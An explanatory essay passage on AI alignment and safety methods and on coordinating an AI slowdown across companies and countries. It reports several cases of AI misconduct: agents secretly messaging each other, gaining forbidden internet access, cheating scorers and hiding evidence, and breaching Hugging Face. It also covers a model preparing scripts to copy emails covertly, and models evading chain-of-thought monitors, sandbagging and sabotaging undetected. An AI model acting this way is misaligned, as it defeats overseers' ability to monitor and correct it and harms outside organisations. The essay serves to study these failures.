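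*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents that had an incentive to lie in conversations with simulated customers. Training for honesty significantly reduced how often they lied. Another kind of training made their lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent, so counting lies alone would have missed the change. The training experiments covered only a few open models.

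Lie detectors for AI are hard to evaluate for a related reason. Researchers usually test them on models trained to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that such models often admit to lying when asked. A detector can do very well on them and still fail on a more capable model that denies having lied.

Training may even teach a model to behave well only while someone is watching. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) used reinforcement learning to enforce an ordinary business rule that made a model less helpful to certain users, and found that this kind of training can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight. The result matters because the rule was so mundane, whereas earlier experiments had usually set up a much more blatant conflict, such as telling a model to comply with harmful requests.

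A safeguard against one danger can also contribute to another. In October an OpenAI research model was supposed to write a document about health and fitness. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports that it instead prepared scripts to copy outgoing emails secretly to an unauthorised address. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the cause might be the model's training against prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in material a model reads, though OpenAI was uncertain. Automated monitoring caught the problem, and the model never ran the scripts.

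### Ten alignment failures in August

The most impressive result of 2026 came from giving this kind of work to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to correct, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers work in Anthropic programmes.

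For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from several tests. They then used what they had learned to try again. Another test was kept hidden so that they couldn't succeed just by tuning a model to the tests they knew about. The best method improved the hidden score for all ten faults, and the gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger.

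The mitigation was partial. In two comparisons on flattery, the complete set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test about 150 methods and people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the finding matters even if people would have won on equal terms.

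The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly for resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The figure counts only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues write that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The experiment provides little evidence about superintelligence. All ten faults already had tests, and nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't thought of. Most of the target models had only two to seven billion weights and were much weaker than the agents improving them, whereas people trying to align a superintelligence would be much weaker than the system they were working on. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

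The researchers also ran a small test of the opposite case, in which a weaker model works on aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a general index of AI capability, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After 60 hours, the early version reached 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is promising, but the capability gap between the two models is very small, and the agents used the same audit to choose the winning method and to measure its success.

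*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong on a larger scale. Much alignment research involves questions with no clear test, such as whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. If automated researchers made systematic mistakes on such questions and people didn't notice, a company could become wrongly confident that it had aligned its next model. This could happen even if the automated researchers were trying to help.

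### Audits and Anthropic's "bumpers"

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to catch and correct misalignment in AI systems at about the level of human experts, much as bumpers keep a badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. A company would train a model and audit it in several ways, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and later monitoring it in use. If an audit found signs of misalignment, the company would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. It would repeat this until it saw no more warning signs, or change plans if the model kept failing.

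According to the proposal, no single audit would be reliable, so it relies on half a dozen or so that fail in different ways. The earlier calculation about layers of safeguards applies here too. Anthropic's evidence is modest. In its first major trial of such audits, under fairly favourable conditions, several methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing had missed. Staff also found a partly trained version of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks. Changing its training reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

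Each time a company changes a model until it passes its audits, it risks selecting a model that is better at passing without being better aligned. Anthropic thinks that a company with many excellent audits might safely repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three could go wrong after a few repetitions.

An invented example shows how much depends on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose an audit passes every aligned model and 10% of misaligned ones, and a company keeps training new models until one passes:

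- **If half of its attempts produce an aligned model,** a model that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned.
- **If only one attempt in ten does,** that chance is 47%.
- **If retraining also makes misaligned models better at passing, so that half of them do,** the chance in this harder case is 82%, not much below the 90% it would be without an audit.

The company would have some idea whether alignment was hard, because models would fail much more often if it were. But it would have to stop in response to those failures, and a company facing competition might prefer to try again.

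Models that recognise tests make audits less informative. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects later versions will always know, unless OpenAI changes course. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass several audits for the same bad reason. Researchers can try to limit this awareness. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased it, but this works only if the awareness is visible.

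OpenAI is also allowing outside audits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Their findings should be more useful than another set of scores from OpenAI, but the work has just begun.

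### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI can read these steps and warn staff if the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

The July attack allowed an unusually realistic test of monitors that read models' reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors but wasn't running them on the evaluation that went wrong. When it later applied its current monitors to the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that readable reasoning can help. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, an advantage they won't have against a new one.

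Its next flagship model was harder to monitor. The Stack quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra as finding "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the report's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several of OpenAI's tests:

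| OpenAI's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible | 48% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | More | About half as much |
| Ability to control what it writes in its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first result comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the July attack, and the figures in the last row come from Forkast. The results in the table could mean that the model is better aligned, better at hiding its misbehaviour, or a bit of both. OpenAI believes that Astra is better aligned, and the fall from 48% to zero is hard to dismiss. But the less a model's reasoning reveals, the harder it is to tell from a good score why the model behaved well.

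OpenAI's most worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. The model deliberately underperformed without being detected, and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's later report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading monitors in some tests. He accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

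Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new, more efficient design in which part of the reasoning isn't in natural language. Jakub Pachocki and several of his colleagues at OpenAI said the first press report about this had caused undue alarm. If the design makes reasoning harder to read, keeping it readable could require a company to give up efficiency that its rivals would gain. Readable reasoning also does little against a misaligned system that can plan harm without writing anything down.

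### How safeguards failed in 2026

OpenAI had plenty of time to prevent the July attack. Its agents began leaving messages for one another through an unauthorised channel on 12 May, during training. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In early July, the staff who dealt with a related security problem didn't know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message and six days after the main attack on Hugging Face.

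The attack can be explained without assuming that the agents wanted power. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating in complicated ways, and they rarely gave up. Most of them already had the answer they needed but expected the scoring system to reject it. They were wrong, so the attack did not improve their scores.

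Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how to trick the scorer. They tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A few refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. So OpenAI's efforts to align these models had some effect, but not enough to prevent the attack.

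OpenAI's safeguards might have worked if the company had used them. It later found that the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the main failure was in management, which a company can correct. But OpenAI had also tested the sealed environment meant to contain the agents, and they still got out. Outsiders haven't checked either conclusion, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

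Some of Anthropic's three breaches had a simpler cause. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, explains that configuration errors left routes to the internet open, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. A model in that position could attack a real organisation while following its instructions. More careful engineering would prevent this kind of accident, but better alignment might not.

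OpenAI made many changes after July, yet on 20 September another model in training got limited internet access. The pause that followed lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The October email case suggests that monitoring has improved, but it is a single example, and the agent's behaviour was not especially well hidden.

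California has sued OpenAI over its safety record. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may count the incidents differently, but even far fewer would show that safeguards that look good in a test can fail when a busy company has to apply them everywhere.

### Do these methods work on systems smarter than their overseers?

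The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". Most of the experiments above don't address this, because the researchers could check the results. They knew which documents they had removed, which answers were lies and which tasks were impossible. People might not be able to check a superintelligence's work.

The best reason for optimism is that the methods may not have to work on superintelligence directly. Anthropic acknowledges that the assumptions behind its bumpers are likely to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman. It plans to align systems at about human level, then use them to speed up the research needed for stronger ones. The August experiment supports part of this plan, since AI systems did useful alignment work cheaply and people could verify it. The plan also requires companies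 to keep their systems near human level long enough to use that help, which is an argument for combining technical work with a slower pace.

There is some evidence that methods carry over to larger models. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and the training methods from August worked on models several times bigger, but all of these models were far below human level at most things. The most direct evidence from frontier models is about monitoring, and it is unfavorable. Within a few months, OpenAI's models became harder to monitor and more aware of tests, while they were still weak enough for the company to measure both changes. A safeguard that works now may therefore not keep working, though this doesn't prove that oversight must fail, since a company could choose a more readable design.

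Yudkowsky would go further and say that we can learn almost nothing from success on weak systems about the first one that could kill everyone. That seems too strong for systems only slightly more capable than today's, where the same faults keep appearing and engineers can learn from them. It is much more plausible for a system that can recognise every test and understand its safeguards better than the people who built them. Technical steps could still reduce the risk of losing control by getting humanity safely through the stage in between, but how much depends on whether anyone solves the harder problem during that time.

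Protection against misuse is less exposed to this problem, because the opponents are human. A stolen model is dangerous whether or not it is smarter than its developers, and preventing the theft helps in either case. But as models improve, safeguards have to improve too, just to keep the danger constant. If a better model enabled 300 people to attempt an attack instead of 100, a safeguard that still stopped 70% of them would leave 90 attempts, almost as many as the original 100 with no safeguard.

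## What happens if only some companies or countries slow down?

Safety work takes time, so a company that slows down to do it may fall behind one that doesn't. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a mathematical model simple enough to work through by hand.

### The race model

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is the chance that its AI is safe. If the winner chose a caution level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

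A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the two teams, so at an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a caution of *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − 0.3, and its chance of a safe victory then equals the caution it chose. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − enmity) to the rival, so overtaking is better for it whenever *s* is greater than 0.3 divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, the leader can't choose more than 0.3 without losing the race, and at 0.3 the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose up to 0.6. If the leader were ahead by only 0.1, these limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

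More rivals usually mean a smaller lead. If the teams' skills are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of two teams leads by a third on average, and the best of five by only a sixth. With an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in caution could win the race.

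The model leaves out a lot. Everyone chooses once, so nobody can slow down, see how the others respond and speed up again. Teams can't sign agreements, copy each other or share safety research. Caution always slows a team down in the model, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He thinks a steadier pace might be as fast as a sprint. The percentages above show why a team with a small lead over a hated rival has little room for caution, but given these simplifications they aren't forecasts.

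### Do rivals have to race?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, thinks people are too quick to assume that countries will race whatever their rivals do. In his two-country example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, and 60% if the other one does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world falls somewhere between what the two countries want. When the other country is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But when it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the benefit of building superintelligence first.

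In this example, whether mutual restraint lasts depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose a world led by your own country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, a world led by your rival is worth something in between, and the shared outcome is halfway between the two countries' worlds. Holding back is then better as long as the rival's world is worth more than about 0.11. So a government should break mutual restraint only if it thinks losing would be almost as bad as extinction.

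Some officials talk as if leading in AI matters more than anything else. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Carlsmith writes that a government which doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead anyway and may not even want an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as pointing out that shortly after the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with over $53 billion of investment.

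The New Indian Express also describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the newspaper's view, Amodei's September essay assumes the last outcome. In the model, a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips.

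### A three-month lead

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops improving its models for six weeks while the rival continues at its usual speed. When the developer resumes, it is still six weeks ahead and has had six weeks for safety work. If it stops for six months instead, the rival catches up after three months and is three months ahead by the end.

Carlsmith calls the first choice "burning a lead" and the second "dropping out of the race". A company that burns a lead can slow down only for as long as the lead lasts. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one acting alone could slow down for weeks or perhaps a couple of months. A company that drops out can take as long as it likes, but its work reduces the danger only if those still racing use it. Carlsmith notes that such a company could devote more of its resources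 to safety research and give the results away. It might also drop out because it refuses to risk destroying humanity, even if somebody else will.

### How far ahead is the US?

A country could slow down for longer than a company could before its rivals caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects several estimates of the American lead over China, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

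| Source | Months | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | 7 | Average gap between American and Chinese models, by date of public release |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 | Gap in scores across dozens of tests |
| David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours | 6–9 | His own judgement |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 | Epoch's gap, plus two months for models that American companies haven't released |
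| Scher and colleagues | About 6 | Time for the nearest Chinese company to catch up if only the US paused |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | 12 | Time for a follower six months behind to catch a leader that stops |
| Institute for Progress, cited by ChinaTalk | 13 | The lead that American computing power should produce if nobody copied |

The first three figures agree fairly well because they compare models that people can use. The fourth is higher because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. That partly reflects the same gap, since most leading Chinese companies publish their weights.

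The larger figures at the bottom measure different things. A Chinese company that is six months behind is where American companies were six months ago. If they stopped, it might need more than six months to catch up, because it may have got this far partly by copying them. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months assumes that the follower keeps up its speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, so catching up takes twice as long.

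### What followers copy

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. The companies distil American models, read about promising techniques, hire or spy on people who know the secrets, and buy specialised training data at a much lower price a few months after American companies do. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation alone recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that American computing power should produce. ChinaTalk suspects that all these methods together recover somewhat more.

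This changes the example of the three-month lead. Suppose the rival got 81% of its progress from the leader, and this help shrank proportionally as the gap closed. After a six-week delay, the leader would be about 1.8 months ahead instead of 1.5. After a six-month delay, the two would be roughly level, instead of the rival being three months ahead. The gap would open again when the leader returned to full speed, because the rival couldn't keep up on its own. However, the 81% figure is an assumption about China, and OpenAI and Anthropic presumably rely less on each other.

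A leader could also slow down without stopping completely. By the same figures, the follower's own research supplies 19% of its speed, so a leader that halved its pace would stay ahead, at least at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that even a slowdown like this shortens the time the follower later needs to catch up.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would erase much of their lead over Chinese companies, but probably not all of it. Holding models back from release might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy. But it would do little to reduce the danger from unreleased models.

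How long this dependence will last is uncertain. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But customers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes and tests code, even if they can't see its reasoning, and a rival can train on those actions. Better defences would help a cautious leader, because its rivals would gain less from what it had already built. Theft of its models' weights would hurt it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by stealing weights or secrets.

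### Export controls

Chips are harder to copy than models. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects tighter controls and better security to widen the American lead in the next three to five years.

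Parrack thinks America's advantage in computing power matters more than the few months between American and Chinese models. He puts it at about nine to one in total. (Other estimates range from five to one to sixteen to one, partly because some compare countries and others compare leading companies.) A top American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Even after using its whole lead for safety, the American company could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument, estimating that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years.

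If Parrack is right, the US can slow down for longer than the gap between models suggests without losing its lead, but only while the controls work. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists several weaknesses. Smugglers bring chips through Southeast Asia, and the Trump administration has been willing to sell China some fairly advanced ones. If Washington tightens the controls, Beijing can restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need. Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The chip-tracking measures proposed for the annual defence bill should help against smuggling but would do less about renting, since a Chinese company can use a chip remotely while it stays where its owner declared it.

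Export controls may also make China less willing to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". The controls give the US time to slow down but make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, so their value depends on whether the US uses that time.

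A country that plans to slow down once it is far enough ahead might not do so. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and existing policy seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better. Without a figure agreed in advance, a country could keep putting off a slowdown by saying it needs a larger lead.

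### Agreements between companies

In the race model, companies that agree on a common pace behave like one team, so the lead that matters is their lead over the best company outside the agreement. If the leading American companies slowed down together, they could use up their lead over China instead of their much smaller leads over each other. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to start setting standards together now because laws take time to pass.

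Antitrust law is the main obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and The New Indian Express reports that he wants a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that this is a way for established companies to protect themselves from newcomers and open models.

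The objection is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would also save each company the expense of racing. Shared testing methods would raise less suspicion than a shared limit on the pace of development, but they would also slow development less. A waiver could be limited to terms that a government agency had approved and published, so outsiders could see whether the companies had agreed to anything besides safety.

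Regulation would avoid the problem by binding companies that didn't want to slow down. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation than about international agreements. A domestic regulator doesn't build AI, so it can examine each company's evidence of safety without passing secrets to competitors, much as aviation regulators do. But Barnett and Scher ask whether American companies' foreign subsidiaries and contractors would make dangerous work hard to shut down.

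### Agreements with China

Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the US and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years, whereas they expect only six months from an American pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It also predicts that only rich states with their own AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence first. If so, an agreement among a few governments would cover most of the danger for a while.

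Amodei describes several levels of agreement between the two countries. They could begin by banning certain uses, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, then test models for acute dangers, then limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI would be the hardest to agree on, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. According to Kumari, he wants any agreement to be either strongly verified or narrow enough that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage.

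The speed limit may not meet either condition. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei cites SALT as a precedent, but those Cold War agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside.

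Each government could promise to hold back only while the other does. This works only if each can discover cheating early enough to respond. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a follower that cheats two years later needs less than six months. After about 19 months, the time left to respond is too short to support a voluntary agreement. A conditional agreement therefore needs either inspections that get stricter over time or a limit on the growth of computing power.

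Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Carlsmith cites a rate of progress at which the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would reach the paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. He expects progress to be slower during a pause but doubts that governments could sustain one for decades. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of sustaining a pause for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

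Carlsmith sees another difficulty in any agreement that lets development continue once it is safe. Inspectors would need to study a company's methods before approving its next model. If some of them worked for a rival government, the company's secrets could reach that government's hidden projects and shorten the time gained by slowing down. An agreement that stopped all development would avoid this, but he thinks governments would be less likely to accept it.

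So far the two countries have agreed to much less. In November 2024 they reached an understanding that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI, as the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* notes. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced further talks and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded these steps in a footnote to his second essay.

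A hotline for reporting accidents could make a slowdown more likely, even though it doesn't slow anyone down itself. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about other teams' abilities is dangerous, but what a government learns from accident reports is how dangerous the technology is. If the KU Leuven model is right, such news might persuade a laggard to stop sprinting.

### Middle powers

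Countries without frontier companies still have customers those companies want. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members should jointly require tests and independent audits before a model can enter their markets. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

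Losing all these markets at once would be expensive for an American company, so the proposal could make safety tests common even without a US law. But like the EU's power over releases, it wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally. It would also have less effect on Chinese developers that publish their weights, because anyone can download the weights even if the developer never enters the market.

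Middle powers also have some influence over hardware. Southeast Asian governments could restrict who rents the chips in their data centres, and the Netherlands and Taiwan control essential parts of the chip supply. Using this influence would do more than rules about sales to stop a reckless developer from overtaking a careful one.

### The threat of sabotage

A government that has slowed down could also threaten to sabotage the projects of rivals that haven't. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope the fear of sabotage will restrain every country's most dangerous work. He counts it as a serious advantage that such a system could develop out of existing rivalries without anyone designing it. But like Barnett and Scher, he doubts it would be stable, since it would collapse if a country learned to defend its data centres.

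The threat of sabotage works best against large data centres, which spies and satellites can find. It does little against a small group with a better algorithm. It also requires close surveillance, especially of a strong rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Export controls therefore make deterrence easier. Sabotage seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one.

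### Is partial coordination worth having?

None of these measures can guarantee that everybody slows down. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that where strong institutions don't exist, people should judge a measure by whether it improves coordination compared with the present, rather than by whether it guarantees a universal slowdown.

Mengesha proposes a public register where companies and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Some might deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act. He cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster. When players didn't know exactly where the danger began, cooperation broke down, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood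 the stakes. AI developers face similar uncertainty, and knowing how the others would respond might make each of them more willing to hold back.

The register is mainly a way to prepare for failures, so it isn't evidence that a partial slowdown works. But Mengesha's test also makes sense for slowdowns, provided the comparison includes who gains from them. A measure can improve coordination among careful companies and still increase the danger if it lets a reckless one take the lead.

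Carlsmith also thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and he wants governments to be able to slow AI down when safety requires it. He worries most that international restraint could concentrate power, particularly if one country enforced it through military dominance. He also fears that democracies could give up an advantage to authoritarian states, and he criticises other safety advocates for refusing to admit this. He thinks these dangers could sometimes be a reason to reject a slowdown even while a real risk of misalignment remained.

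### When does a short delay help?

Delay does harm even if no competitor overtakes those who slow down. About 0.75% of people worldwide die each year, and Carlsmith cites a 2026 analysis by Bostrom which assumes that a safe superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. Bostrom considers only people alive today and finds that a delay of a few years at most would be worthwhile. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay. On either view, a short delay does little harm. Fewer than 0.1% of people would die over six weeks, so the delay would only have to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by about a tenth of a percentage point to compensate.

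Losing the lead is usually the greater drawback, which makes timing important. In the race model, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so a company that uses up half its lead early can be only half as cautious in the final stretch. Delay is most useful close to a dangerous level of capability, when researchers can study models that resemble the ones they fear and use those models to help with alignment. But nobody knows exactly where that level is, so a company that saves its whole lead for the last moment may wait too long.

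A company that slows down also has to spend the time on safety. If it stops training but its researchers spend six weeks planning a better training run, it may recover most of the lost capability without reducing the risk. If it spends six months on excellent safety research but a less careful rival overtakes it and ignores the results, the slowdown mainly changes who leads. The same research could justify losing the lead if the rival adopted it, either by choice or because the law required it.

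Some safety work can even protect a lead. If a company prevented a theft of its model weights by delaying six weeks to secure them, it would lose six weeks but keep a rival from gaining several months at once.

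## Do small steps lead to stronger ones or replace them?

Some partial measures reduce the danger only slightly by themselves. A hotline for reporting AI incidents doesn't slow anyone down, and Anthropic's 14-day rule places little burden on the company. Such measures could still matter a lot if they led to inspections or a legal limit on the speed of AI development. They could also do harm if they convinced people that somebody had already dealt with the problem.

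Small steps may make stronger ones easier by creating organisations with trained staff, producing evidence about the danger and getting companies used to inspection. Alternatively, a weak law may take the place of a stronger one by letting politicians claim success and using up the public's will to act. MIRI's staged path to a halt relies on the first hypothesis.

### Nuclear tests

In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but they couldn't agree on how to detect underground ones. Other agreements followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. It is still not in force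 because nine countries that must ratify it haven't done so.

The arms race continued despite the 1963 treaty. Both superpowers carried out more tests underground after it than they had carried out in total before it, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. They hesitate to call even the START treaty of 1991 a deep agreement, although it cut the warheads it covered by 40%, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons no longer existed.

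A complete test ban became possible because seismologists learned to detect much smaller explosions and the Cold War ended. The 1963 treaty probably did little to cause either change. It removed most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, so it may have weakened the pressure for a full ban.

AI has a similar problem, since inspectors can't see from outside what a data centre is doing. A first agreement would probably leave out whatever inspectors couldn't check. A law that covered only released models would let companies continue their riskiest work internally, much as the superpowers continued testing underground. Better verification might close the gap later, but few people in this debate expect to have 33 years to wait for it.

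### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a much better example of a stepping stone. Rich countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

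Several features of the agreement and the industry made fast tightening possible:

- **Regular scientific reviews.** Panels of experts reported to the members every few years, and the early evidence kept getting worse.
- **Tightening by vote.** Members could lower the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without asking every parliament to ratify a new one.
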